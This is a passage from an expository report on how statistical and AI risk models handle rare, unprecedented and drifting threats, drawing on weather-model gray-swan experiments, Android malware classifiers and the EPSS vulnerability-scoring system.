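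β-NLL does not reliably solve that second problem. In an inference task in *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), it barely changed the average error and left the model overconfident. On the other hand, Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, found that predicting a variance improved forecasts of electricity prices in 28 of 30 comparisons. The Gaussian versions in that test used β-NLL at 0.5, so the result supports the corrected method and not the original. Together, these studies suggest that the vicious circle is real but avoidable, and that developers should check for it in the regions they care about.

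### Giving rare cases more weight

Developers often handle rare events by duplicating them in the training data, dropping some of the harmless cases, or giving the rare events more weight. All three methods distort the model's probabilities. Suppose 1% of cases are threats, but the training sample contains equal numbers of threats and harmless cases. A score of 80% from that model corresponds to a true probability of 3.9%, so staff who examined 100 such cases would find about four threats instead of the expected 80.

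King and Zeng give the correction for logistic regression, which is to subtract

ln[ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (s/(1 − s)) ]

from the baseline, where τ is the true share of events and s is their share in the training sample. In this example the amount is 4.6. The correction requires a good estimate of τ, such as one from random inspections. Without it, a hazard whose model used a balanced sample would rank far above an equally risky hazard whose model did not.

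If a logistic regression has the right features and form, balancing the sample leaves the feature weights about the same on average, so it doesn't improve the ranking. But it can save a lot of effort. King and Zeng describe a dataset with 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, of which only 1,042 were at war. A researcher could keep all the wars and two to five times as many peaceful pairs, then use the time saved to measure better features, which would help most in predicting low-signal threats.

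Changing the weights can change what more flexible models learn. Zhou and colleagues tested a method that weights each case by how rare its label is, after smoothing so that neighboring label values share information. The table shows average errors before and after weighting.

| Task | Rare labels | Common labels |
|---|---|---|
| Age, IMDB-WIKI photographs | 25.5 → 22.8 | 7.05 → 7.06 |
| Age, AgeDB photographs | 13.4 → 11.5 | 6.74 → 7.37 |
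| Protein fitness | 7.37 → 4.36 | 2.53 → 1.94 |
| Depth in indoor scenes | 1.44 → 1.33 | 0.32 → 0.39 |

With weighting, the error on rare labels fell in all four tasks, but the error on common labels rose noticeably in two of them. Whether weighting is worthwhile therefore depends on how much the rare cases matter. In the first task, the error on rare ages was still three times the error on common ones.

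Extra weight also magnifies any bias in the sample of events. King and Zeng give the example of a researcher who compares liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients differ from the others partly because they sought medical care and got the right tests, so a model could use signs of access to care as signs of cancer, and giving the patients' records more weight would not correct this.

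### Calibrating within groups

A model may underestimate a rare hazard because it uses the same weights for a common one. *Learning Statistical Models Which Predict Well Across Many Rare Categories* (2023) considers two categories that contain 7/8 and 1/8 of the cases. Suppose the ideal value of a shared weight is 10 for the large category and 20 for the small one, and the penalty grows with the square of the distance from the ideal. Training settles on 11.25. Increasing the weight slightly from there would help each case in the small category seven times as much as it would hurt each case in the large one, but the large category has seven times as many cases, so the total penalty would not fall.

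Giving each category its own weight removes the compromise, but a smaller error can remain. Training usually stops when further changes would barely reduce the average error across all cases. If a category contains one case in a thousand, its predictions hardly affect that average, so they can still be quite poor when training stops.

Ordinary recalibration fits one curve from scores to observed frequencies for all cases. It can correct scores that are all too low, but a curve that only rises cannot change their order. Calibrating each group separately can change the order. For hazard B, staff found 25 threats in 200 examinations, or 12.5%, where the model had predicted 5.8%. If they give the model's score the weight of 100 earlier cases, the new score is (5.8 + 25)/300, or about 10.3%. B should then rank above A if a B case does more than about 4.7 times as much harm as an A case, compared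 with 8.3 times under the old score.

This correction needs a random sample of labeled cases from each group, preferably cases the model did not train on. Estimating a rate near 20% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 cases. Estimating a rate near 1% to within half a point takes about 1,500. Many groups will be too small for that, and correcting each one to its raw rate would again put small categories at both ends of the list.

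Shrinkage is a compromise between keeping a model's score and replacing it with the observed threat rate. Suppose a model gives two groups a score of 3%, and staff give that score the same weight as 100 inspected cases. Inspectors then find 40 threats in 1,000 cases from one group (4%) and 1 in 50 from the other (2%). The new scores are 3.9% and 2.7%. The first group's score moves further because its sample is larger. These corrections hold only while the groups' threat rates stay the same, so a group whose risk is changing needs new labels.

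### Weighting by harm

Developers can also give errors on harmful incidents more weight, but the obvious way of doing so can produce the wrong ranking. In the original month, A's sign appeared in 90 threats and 98 harmless cases, and B's sign appeared in 30 threats and 490 harmless cases. Suppose a B case does ten times as much harm as an A case, so developers count each B case ten times when they train the model.

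The score for B's sign is now 300/(300 + 490), or 38%, and the score for A's sign is still 48%. A ranks first even though its expected harm is lower, at 0.48 units per examination against 0.58 for B. The weighted model inflates the number of cases along with the harm, so its score is neither a probability nor an expected harm. Either multiplying separate predictions of probability and harm or predicting the amount of harm directly, as the better tax models did, gives the right order.

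All of these methods require a harm estimate for each incident, and a few large incidents can dominate the result. The standard measure of this is the effective number of incidents, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 99 incidents that each did 1 unit of harm and one that did 1,000, the effective number is about 1.2, so the model would learn mostly from the particulars of the one large incident. Weighting also can't add examples of losses larger than any in the record.

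### Hazards with no labels

Suppose nobody has recorded a B case, and the files list all 520 cases with B's sign as harmless. Oversampling and harm weighting can't help, because there are no recorded B cases to copy or give more weight. Calibrating within this group compares the model's score with a recorded rate of zero, so it would appear to confirm that the hazard doesn't exist.

Shrinkage keeps the score above zero. With a starting assumption of 1 incident in 100, the score is 1/620, or 0.16%. But if another 520 unexamined cases are recorded as harmless every month, the score will fall to about 0.02% within a year. Marking unexamined cases as unknown would keep the score at 1%, which is well below the true 5.8% and comes entirely from experience with other hazards.

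Partial records are easier to correct. If the files contain 10 of the 30 B cases with the sign, the apparent rate is 1.9%, and an agency that knows its records include a third of such cases can multiply that rate by three. It has to learn that fraction from an independent source, such as a survey. This correction doesn't work when no cases are recorded, because the apparent rate is zero.

Staff would have to examine some of the 520 cases. A random 50 would contain about three threats, and finding them would raise the shrunken score from 1% to about 2.7%. Examining all 520 would raise it to 5%.

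## Can a learned model foresee an event beyond anything in its record?

Staff who know hazard B's warning sign can look for B cases even when the files contain none. It is harder to prepare for an event stronger than any on record, because no past case shows how it develops. Weather forecasting is a good place to study this problem because instruments measure the weather whether or not anyone expected it, and forecasters can compare a learned model with one built on the laws of physics. AI weather models predict conditions and don't choose which cases get attention, as risk prioritizers do. But they also learn from a limited record, and a prioritizer that scores hazards by severity has to make a similar prediction.

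### Hiding the strongest storms

Meteorologists use the term "gray swan" for an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial gray swans by removing strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and repeats that step to forecast further ahead. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

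Stronger cyclones have lower air pressure at their centers. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics, which is roughly equivalent to removing all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-point scale. This removed a quarter of the samples, so they trained another version on a record that was just as short but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights and tested the models on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

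| Training record | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| No strong storms anywhere in the tropics | Far too weak |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | Much better in that basin than with none anywhere |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Much better in that basin than with none anywhere |

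Hurricane Lee is a clear example. Its winds rose by 85 mph in one day in 2023, and its pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa. Almost all the forecasts from models trained on the complete record or a randomly shortened one also fell below 970 hPa, though about a day late. The models trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and then recover slowly, and none of their forecasts fell below 980 hPa. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output would have indicated a problem.

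The pattern held across the 20 storms. Even when the forecast started from a storm stronger than any in the reduced record, the model weakened it. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

The versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather. The models trained without strong storms also predicted the paths of Category 5 cyclones, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 cyclones, about as well as the others. An organization that judged them by average accuracy would have had no reason to expect them to fail on the most destructive storms.

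The lack of strong examples is a likelier explanation than a failure to learn the physics of cyclones. In a real cyclone, the winds around the center roughly balance the inward pull of the pressure difference. Sun and colleagues found that forecasts from models trained on the complete record violated this balance near the center about as badly as forecasts from models trained on the reduced one.

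### Learning from similar storms elsewhere

The reduced record still contained plenty of storms with pressures below 988 hPa, but these were mid-latitude storms, which didn't help because they work differently from tropical cyclones. Heat from condensing water drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds blow close to the center. Mid-latitude storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and their very low pressure often comes with light winds. FourCastNet's input includes 20 atmospheric variables, so the two kinds of storm look quite different in the data even when their pressures match.

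Training on strong cyclones from another ocean helped models predict strong cyclones in the western Pacific. Models trained without any strong storms from the western Pacific still predicted that all 13 Category 5 cyclones tested there would strengthen. For 3 of the 13, they did about as well as models trained on the complete record. Sun and colleagues call this transfer *translocation*, as distinct from *extrapolation*, which would mean learning about strong storms from weak ones.

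Translocation may also explain a successful forecast of extreme rain in Dubai. On April 16, 2024, Dubai Airport received 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues averaged the rain over a 100-kilometer square around the city. This average peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, predicted a peak of 55 mm five days ahead and about 41 mm eight days ahead. AIFS, another AI model, also forecast the event (*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, 2026).

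The rain was unprecedented for Dubai, but the training data included many storms of the same type that brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would have tested directly whether it had learned from them, but it would have cost too much. Instead, Sun and colleagues traced which inputs affect the forecast for Dubai and found some as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. This shows that GraphCast uses distant information, but not which past storms it learned from.

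Similar examples in the record did not always lead to accurate forecasts. Sun and colleagues also looked at the five wettest storms of this type in 2020–2023, which brought roughly 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included a storm with 126 mm.

This is partly because training discourages sharp forecasts. A forecast that puts a downpour in the wrong place is penalized twice, once for the rain that didn't fall there and once for the rain it missed, so spreading the rain out is safer. FuXi, another AI model, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead, when the location was less uncertain. The 44 mm forecast is above the local record, so a fixed ceiling can't explain the 25 mm one.

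### Record-breaking weather in general

A few well-studied storms can't show how often AI models fail. To look for a general pattern, Zhang and colleagues counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a point on land went beyond every value for that calendar month in 1979–2017. For 2020, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Neighboring points often break records in the same heatwave, so the number of independent events is much smaller.

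Across all of that year's weather, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than the physics-based model HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). A third AI model, Pangu-Weather, did not, but all three predicted wind better than HRES. On record-breaking weather alone, HRES had smaller errors than all three at nearly every lead time. To avoid the forecaster's dilemma, Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases selected by whether both models had forecast a record, and HRES again did better. The AI models forecast too few records, and their underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the previous record was broken. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a soft ceiling on the models' forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

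The growing underestimates are weaker evidence of a ceiling than they seem. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average outcome can show the same pattern. Suppose forecasters can foresee 80% of the variance in temperature, and the foreseeable and unforeseeable parts both follow bell curves. On days that turn out 5°C above normal, the ideal forecast is 1°C too low on average. On days 10°C above normal, it is 2°C too low, because more of the heat was unforeseeable. The average shortfall grows in proportion to the departure from normal, whether or not 10°C is a record.

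Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. The AI models learned to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates only one of them. This difference explains why the AI forecasts are smoother, but it can't explain the whole gap. The random variation in a single simulation is independent of the random variation in the real weather, so if HRES were a fair draw from the possible outcomes, it would fall as far short of records, on average, as the ideal average does. It would also be above the average of the physics-based forecasts in about half of record cases, but Wessel and colleagues found it above in more than 80%. HRES must therefore either contain extra information about records or lean toward extremes.

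Zhang and colleagues also found that the AI models' forecasts of records were positively correlated, and concluded that the models tend to make errors on the same events. This is plausible because the models share training data. But any two models with some skill will agree fairly often because both are partly right. A better test would be whether two AI models miss the same records more often than an AI model and an equally accurate physics-based model do.

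The ranking for temperature also depends on which dataset the forecasts are scored against. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed standard practice and scored the AI models against ERA5, but HRES against its own analysis of the weather at the start of each forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid, scoring all models against the same reference. The AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors when it was the HRES analysis. HRES had smaller errors on observed wind records with either reference, so the evidence of an AI weakness is stronger for wind than for temperature.

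ERA5 and the HRES analysis often disagree about extremes. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 were in both. Temperature is closely measured, so labels for the worst cases in other fields may be even less reliable.

### Forecasts that give probabilities

A model that predicts only the average can hide a real chance of an extreme. Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, and the share that exceeds a threshold serves as the probability of exceeding it. Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat in 2022 from two AI ensembles with those from the leading European physics-based ensemble.

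Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, one of the AI models. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted too many records. On a score that also counts false alarms, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble by 24% at three days ahead, while the corrected ensemble improved on the uncorrected one by 14%. WeatherNext 2 also beat the uncorrected ensemble, though by a smaller margin, when Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations.

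Van Velthoven and colleagues tested forecasts of temperatures well beyond the local record. In two-day forecasts scored against ERA5, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one by 18–34% at the old heat record and by 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. The larger lead is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears, because only 28 observations were so extreme and nearly all the gain came from fewer false alarms. On those 28, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics-based ensemble's. The results for extreme cold are better evidence, because all four AI models did better on the extreme observations themselves. For wind, some of the AI models lost their advantage at longer lead times.

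Success in forecasting tropical cyclones also depends on what one measures. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that WeatherNext 2 forecast storm positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but tended to underestimate peak winds. ERA5, part of the model's training record, also understates cyclone winds, and the model's winds stayed close to ERA5's even after further training on data with stronger winds. A learned model may therefore underestimate extremes partly because its record does.

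None of this contradicts the FourCastNet experiment, because a local record can have precedents elsewhere and these comparisons did not remove those precedents from training. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) tests StormGen, a model that generates plausible rainstorms, after withholding 96 storm periods from its training. These periods had the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, and they included Hurricane Harvey. Given the first rainfall from each one, StormGen generated storms well into the withheld range. However, its input also specified an extreme type of storm, which a forecaster would have to work out.

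### Training on simulated extremes

Unlike reweighting, a physics-based model can generate storms that never happened. Both Sun and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues recommend adding them to the training data. Zhang and colleagues cite FourCastNet's improvement with strong cyclones as a promising sign, although the cyclones in that experiment came from the historical record.

Simulating enough extremes takes a lot of computation, because they are rare in simulations too. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, a conference talk, describes a way to reduce this computation by using a fast AI model to estimate which simulations are heading toward an extreme, then running the slow physics-based model mainly on those. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) instead start from a real storm and search for small changes to its initial conditions that would make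 it worse. They turned Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, into a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012. The altered storm's pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's.

Sun says that linking AI and physics-based models in a feedback loop can improve weather forecasts, especially of rare events (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). The FourCastNet results suggest that the simulated events must develop the same way as the real threat, since strong storms of the wrong type did not help.

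### What carries over to risk prioritizers

A model with a ceiling on predicted severity can still rank threats correctly. Without strong storms in its record, FourCastNet predicted a Category 3 for Hurricane Lee, which would probably still have ranked it above most storms. The ranking can be wrong when a prioritizer multiplies severity by probability. Suppose no recorded incident caused a loss of more than 10 units, and a model never predicts a larger one. A case with a 2% chance of a 100-unit loss has an expected harm of 2 units, but the model scores it at 0.2. It then ranks below a case with a 5% chance of a 10-unit loss, which scores 0.5.

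Records from other organizations should help if the threat works the same way there and the model's input features capture how it works. A customs office that has never seen a certain smuggling method might learn to recognize it from another port's records. Records of large frauds that used a different method would probably help much less, even if the sums were similar. Pooling records is therefore most useful when organizations match incidents by how they happened and not just by how much harm they did.

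Simulation is harder to apply to fraud than to weather. Evidence from far beyond the storm record supports the equations of motion, so a physics-based model can be trusted to some extent on storms unlike any in that record. Even AI weather models depend on physics. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that physics-based models help to produce their training data and usually supply their starting conditions. Engineers can likewise calculate how an elevator brake would behave under a load that nobody has recorded. But a fraud office has no comparable equations for criminal behavior. If it builds a simulator from past frauds, the simulated cases will reflect those frauds and the designers' assumptions, and a model trained on them could become more confident without becoming more accurate.

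The FourCastNet experiment is easier to copy. Each of its 25 models took about a week to train on four specialized chips, whereas many prioritizers are small enough to retrain in minutes. A software-security team could delete every recorded attack of one type, retrain its model and see where it ranks those attacks. The team could then restore the attacks on all but one product and retrain again, to see how much the records from other products help. Repeating this for several types of attack would show which types the model handles badly when they are missing from its training data, even if its average accuracy barely changes. The team can run this test only with attacks it already knows about, so a good result is evidence about a new threat only to the extent that the threat resembles those attacks.

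## What happens when a threat keeps changing its signature?

Deleting an attack from the training data simulates a threat that nobody has recorded yet. Most real threats eventually enter the record, but some soon change again. Suppose a type of fraud changes form every six months, and investigators need three months to label a case. The model has no labeled examples of each form for the first half of its life. Even at the end, the labels cover only the form's first three months, so the current form appears in only 3 of the latest 24 months of training data.

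Suppose a warning sign indicates a 20% chance of fraud under the current form but indicated only a 2% chance before. If the sign is equally common every month, the model's score for it will be roughly the average of the two rates, weighted by the number of months each applied. The table gives that score on the last day of the current form.

| Label delay | Length of training record | Months with the current form | Score (true rate 20%) |
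|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 24 months | 3 | 4.3% |
| 1 month | 24 months | 5 | 5.8% |
| 3 months | 6 months | 3 | 11% |
| 1 month | 6 months | 5 | 17% |

If labels took six months or longer, the score would still be 2%. These underestimates are systematic because their direction is predictable from the delay. The same delay keeps scores too high for forms that have died out.

Shortening the record helps more than speeding up the labels in this example. Unlike faster labels, though, a shorter record makes the scores for threats that haven't changed less reliable, because a quarter of the months contain about a quarter of the incidents.

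### Malware classifiers in time order

Malware is a good test of drift because its writers have a reason to change it. *DRMD* (2025) explains that malware changes to look more like harmless software, while harmless software also changes as developers add features.

Researchers used to overlook changes in a threat's signature. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined classifiers for Android apps, some with published F1 scores of up to 0.99. (F1 combines efficiency and coverage, and 1 is perfect.) It argued that two kinds of bias commonly inflated such results. The first was temporal bias, which arose when researchers split the data without regard to date, so a model could learn from apps newer than the ones in its test. The second was an unrealistic mix of malware and harmless apps. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Its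 efficiency is 95% if half the test apps are malware, but 67% if one in ten is.

Recent tests show that classifiers perform much worse on apps newer than their training data. *Moirae* (2026) trained classifiers on apps from 2011–2016 and tested them on apps from each of the next five years. One classifier's accuracy fell from 92% in 2017 to 62% in 2021, and another's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.60. The classifiers were not retrained over those five years, so a product that is retrained regularly should decline less.

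Some of the decline in such tests may come from a change in the share of harmless apps rather than from drift. Such a change can alter accuracy even if the link between features and harm stays the same. *Better Call Graphs* (2025) also found that performance fell as the gap between training and test data grew, but harmless apps made up 85% of one test set and only 33% of a later one. The competition that *DeepTrust* (2025) describes avoids this problem by keeping nine harmless apps for every malicious one. Its entrants train on apps from 2017–2019 and are tested on four rounds of apps from 2020–2022.

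*TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. Retraining also requires labels, which are scarce. *DRMD* cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store, while an average company can review about 80 by hand. At that rate, a company would label fewer than 1% of the new apps.

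*Moirae* proposes using AI agents to run each app and interpret what it does, without labeled training apps. Accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% in all five years, but by 2021 the method caught only about 77% of the malware, partly because some apps don't show malicious behavior while being observed. The comparison may also favor the agents, since a general-purpose AI model trained after 2021 could have learned about that malware from the internet.

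### How EPSS scores a flaw

EPSS, the public system for scoring software flaws, has a different problem from a malware classifier. The warning signs of exploitation may stay much the same, but there is little evidence about each new flaw at first.

Jacobs and colleagues built version 3 with 1,477 features. Most record the vendor or the type of programming error. Others record the flaw's age, words in its description, mentions on Twitter, and whether attack code is public. Another is whether the flaw appears in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used.

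A detected attack counts as exploitation even if it fails. Between July 2016 and the end of 2022, the project's sensors detected attempts on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws. The model estimates the probability of at least one detected attempt in the next 30 days by adding up the outputs of many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The first version predicted attempts over a year, but users wanted a period that matched their monthly patching cycles. New scores come out daily.

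For the main test, Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data through October 2022, scored every flaw as it stood on December 1, and compared the scores with attempts to exploit them over the next 30 days. The scores closely matched observed frequencies. Their mean squared error was 0.016, compared with 0.040 if every flaw had been given the average probability of about 4%.

Many organizations instead rank flaws by CVSS, a severity score from 0 to 10. The next table compares CVSS with EPSS. The figures for EPSS version 3 come from a test by Jacobs and colleagues, and those for version 4 come from *Introducing EPSS v4*, published in 2025 by Empirical Security, which now develops the model.

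| Strategy | Share of flaws to fix | Efficiency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 9.1 or higher | 15% | 6% | 34% |
| EPSS version 3, same effort | 15% | 24% | 90% |
| CVSS of 7 or higher | 51% | 6% | 75% |
| EPSS version 4, similar coverage | 6% | 47% | about 75% |

This is strong evidence that severity poorly predicts which flaws attackers will try next. But CVSS was never a forecast of attacks, and an organization that ranks flaws by expected harm needs to estimate both severity and the probability of attack.

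Drift seems to be slow for the average flaw. Jacobs and colleagues trained on six months, one year, two years and three years of records, and the length made little difference. Empirical Security says version 3's accuracy fell only slightly over two years.

EPSS version 5 replaced version 4 on June 15, 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scores 0.633 and version 4 scores 0.514 on the same data from May 4, where a random ranking scores about 0.025 and a perfect one scores 1. The improvement is substantial, but it covers more than 318,000 flaws, most of them not new. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a figure that 66% of exploits target flaws at least five years old. A model could therefore improve a lot on average without getting better at new flaws.

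### Attacks that the sensors miss

The test results also depend on what the sensors can detect. Many sensors recognize an attack by a pattern called a signature, so attacks without one can go unlabeled, and this problem isn't limited to web flaws. In a critique of version 2, CERT/CC (2022), a US center that coordinates responses to software flaws, reported that only about 10% of published flaws had signatures. Attacks that occur before a flaw gets its signature also leave no label.

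CERT/CC also noted that EPSS gave low scores to flaws in internet-connected devices that attackers were known to exploit. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that their sensors are less suited to detecting attacks on these devices and on industrial and medical equipment. Version 4 added records of malware activity and detections on individual computers, which should help with some of these gaps. But a test that takes its labels from the same sensors can't measure how many attacks those sensors miss.

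### Does EPSS only follow the news?

CISA's KEV catalog, an independent list of exploited flaws, seems to offer a better test. Parla (2024), in *Efficacy of EPSS in High Severity CVEs found in CISA KEV*, looked up the EPSS version 3 scores of flaws that entered KEV between March 2023 and July 2024. Ninety of them had a severity of at least 9. Of those ninety, 57 were from 2023 or later, and 42 of the 57 had consistently low scores before they entered the catalog, mostly below 10%. All but two of the older flaws had high scores. More than two-thirds of all 250 flaws that entered KEV in the period scored below 0.36, the cutoff at which version 3 had its best F1 score. Parla concludes that EPSS mostly trails exploitation instead of predicting it.

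That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The catalog contains only flaws that attackers exploited, and many of them could have low scores even if every score were correct, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A low score still allows for some chance of exploitation, so checking its accuracy also requires counting the flaws with similar scores that nobody exploited.

The catalog and the model also measure different things. In December 2022, sensors detected exploitation attempts on 53% of the flaws in KEV, so a calibrated score for a typical listed flaw would have been about 53%. The catalog contained only 6% of the flaws with detected attempts that month. As CERT/CC pointed out, a disagreement between KEV and EPSS doesn't show that either is wrong, because attackers may use different methods against different organizations.

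The contrast between old and new flaws is more informative, though part of it reflects hindsight. Parla's example of a success is a flaw in Apache Flink, a data-processing program. It scored 90% for more than a year before it entered KEV in May 2024, but attackers had already exploited it widely in late 2020 and early 2021. Similarly, six of the 57 recent flaws had scores around 36% that jumped the day after they entered KEV. Since a KEV listing is one of the model's inputs, some of that jump was probably automatic.

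Some of Parla's cases are harder to dismiss. One flaw in a Fortinet security product kept a score near zero for six months while in KEV, even though Fortinet supplies sensor data to EPSS. A flaw in Microsoft SharePoint scored near zero for almost five months after researchers demonstrated an attack at a public event. The model did better with a flaw in TeamCity, a tool for building software, which had a high score before it entered KEV. These cases suggest that some scores are too low, but they can't show how common the error is.

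A calibration check limited to new flaws would be a better test, because Jacobs and colleagues' check pools flaws of all ages, which could hide errors on new ones. Outsiders can't easily repeat their check because FIRST, the association that publishes EPSS, doesn't share the underlying data or code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025).

### New flaws on a fixed budget

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, avoided some of these problems by starting with new flaws instead of exploited ones. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, left out flaws already in KEV, and selected the top 5% by each method. They then counted how many of the selected flaws entered KEV in the next 180 days. All EPSS scores came from version 4.

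| | Published March 17–December 31, 2025 | Published January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Flaws in the top 5% | 1,919 | 758 |
| Later entered KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, in EPSS's top 5% | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, in CVSS's top 5% | 5 | 4 |
| Of these, in neither | 21 | 6 |

In the 2025 group, EPSS did far better than chance, since a random 5% would have contained about 2 of the 40. It also clearly beat CVSS, which could have found at most 9 under any tie-breaking rule. Ties mattered because so many flaws had a severity of exactly 9.8 that the rule decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list. In the 2026 group, CVSS could have found anywhere from 1 to 5 flaws depending on the rule, so the result doesn't show which method was better. Eleven flaws are also too few to show that EPSS had declined.

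Coverage was much lower than in the developers' tests, where version 3 covered 82% of exploited flaws by selecting 7.3% of all flaws. In the 2025 group, version 4 covered only 50% of the later KEV entries even when Martinuz and Ceravolo doubled the selection budget to 10%. Newness probably explains some of the gap, but the tests also measured different outcomes, and Martinuz and Ceravolo had removed the flaws that CISA listed soonest.

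Most of these misses look like cases of low ranking. Outside EPSS's top 5%, 24 of 36,449 flaws from the 2025 group later entered KEV, so a team checking those flaws at random would need about 1,500 checks to find one that did. This low rate is a good reason to rank them low unless better evidence becomes available. It doesn't show that their scores were accurate, because EPSS doesn't predict KEV entries.

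A flaw that scores below 0.36 isn't necessarily neglected. One flaw published in December 2025 had an EPSS score of 3.5% after a week, which put it in the top 5%. Its score rose to 64% by day 30, and it entered KEV in March 2026. Parla's method would have counted the first score as low, but a team that could handle only the top 5% would have acted on it.

The same test of version 5 will take longer. For a flaw that was 30 days old when version 5 appeared, the 180 days end on December 12, 2026. Until then, the evidence that version 5 is an improvement comes from its developers' test on flaws of all ages.

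### Adding up a flaw's past scores

FIRST deliberately leaves its sensors' record of past attacks out of EPSS's inputs. When the developers tried including it, the model learned to give very low scores to flaws with no recorded attacks, many of which may simply have gone unobserved. Mell and Spring quote this explanation and conclude that EPSS scores are too low for flaws that attackers have already exploited. (Version 3 does use KEV listings, so it has some information about past attacks.)

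Their proposal, which the US standards agency NIST published, uses a flaw's old scores to estimate the probability that someone has already observed an attack on it. If p₁, p₂ and so on are its scores at the start of successive 30-day periods, the estimate is

LEV = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

with the last score reduced if its period is incomplete. LEV stands for "likely exploited vulnerabilities." For a flaw in SupportCandy, an add-on for websites, none of 20 scores was above 16%, but together they gave an LEV of 70%. Mell and Spring suggest ranking each flaw by the highest of its EPSS score, its LEV, and 100% if it is in KEV.

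"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" describes LEV as a lower bound, because past attacks make future ones more likely. However, the formula can greatly overestimate the chance of past exploitation. Suppose attackers exploit the same 5 of 100 similar flaws every month and never touch the other 95. A calibrated model that can't tell the flaws apart will score each at 5% every month. After 20 months, the formula gives every flaw a 64% chance of past exploitation, although only 5% of them have been exploited.

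Mell and Spring acknowledge that wrongly assuming independence could amplify errors, and that they don't yet know LEV's margin of error. They estimate that 14.6% of all published flaws have been exploited, more than twice the 6.4% in EPSS's records through 2022. The two figures cover different periods, and many of the older scores are less accurate or missing, but an overestimate would fit the example. At a cutoff of 10%, LEV covers no more than 60% of the flaws in KEV. LEV may help find flaws that deserve a second look, but it is not a reliable correction to EPSS.

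### Calibration while a threat changes

Drift can worsen a model's calibration without changing its average score. Suppose 1,000 cases show an old warning sign and score 10%, while another 1,000 show a new sign and score 2%. Fraudsters then change methods, and the true rates become 4% and 8%. The model still predicts the correct total of 120 frauds, but it ranks cases with the new sign below those with the old one when they should rank above. Staff would have to check each sign separately to notice. If they recalibrate with three-month-old labels, they will correct the scores for conditions three months ago.

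Updating the model can also disrupt decisions that rely on fixed score cutoffs. The cutoff with the best F1 score was 0.16 for version 2 of EPSS and 0.36 for version 3. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* records that one recent flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71% on June 15, 2026, the day version 5 appeared. The new model probably caused the rise. A team that fixes the top 5% of flaws is less exposed to such jumps than one that fixes every flaw above a certain score.

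### Tests that respect the calendar

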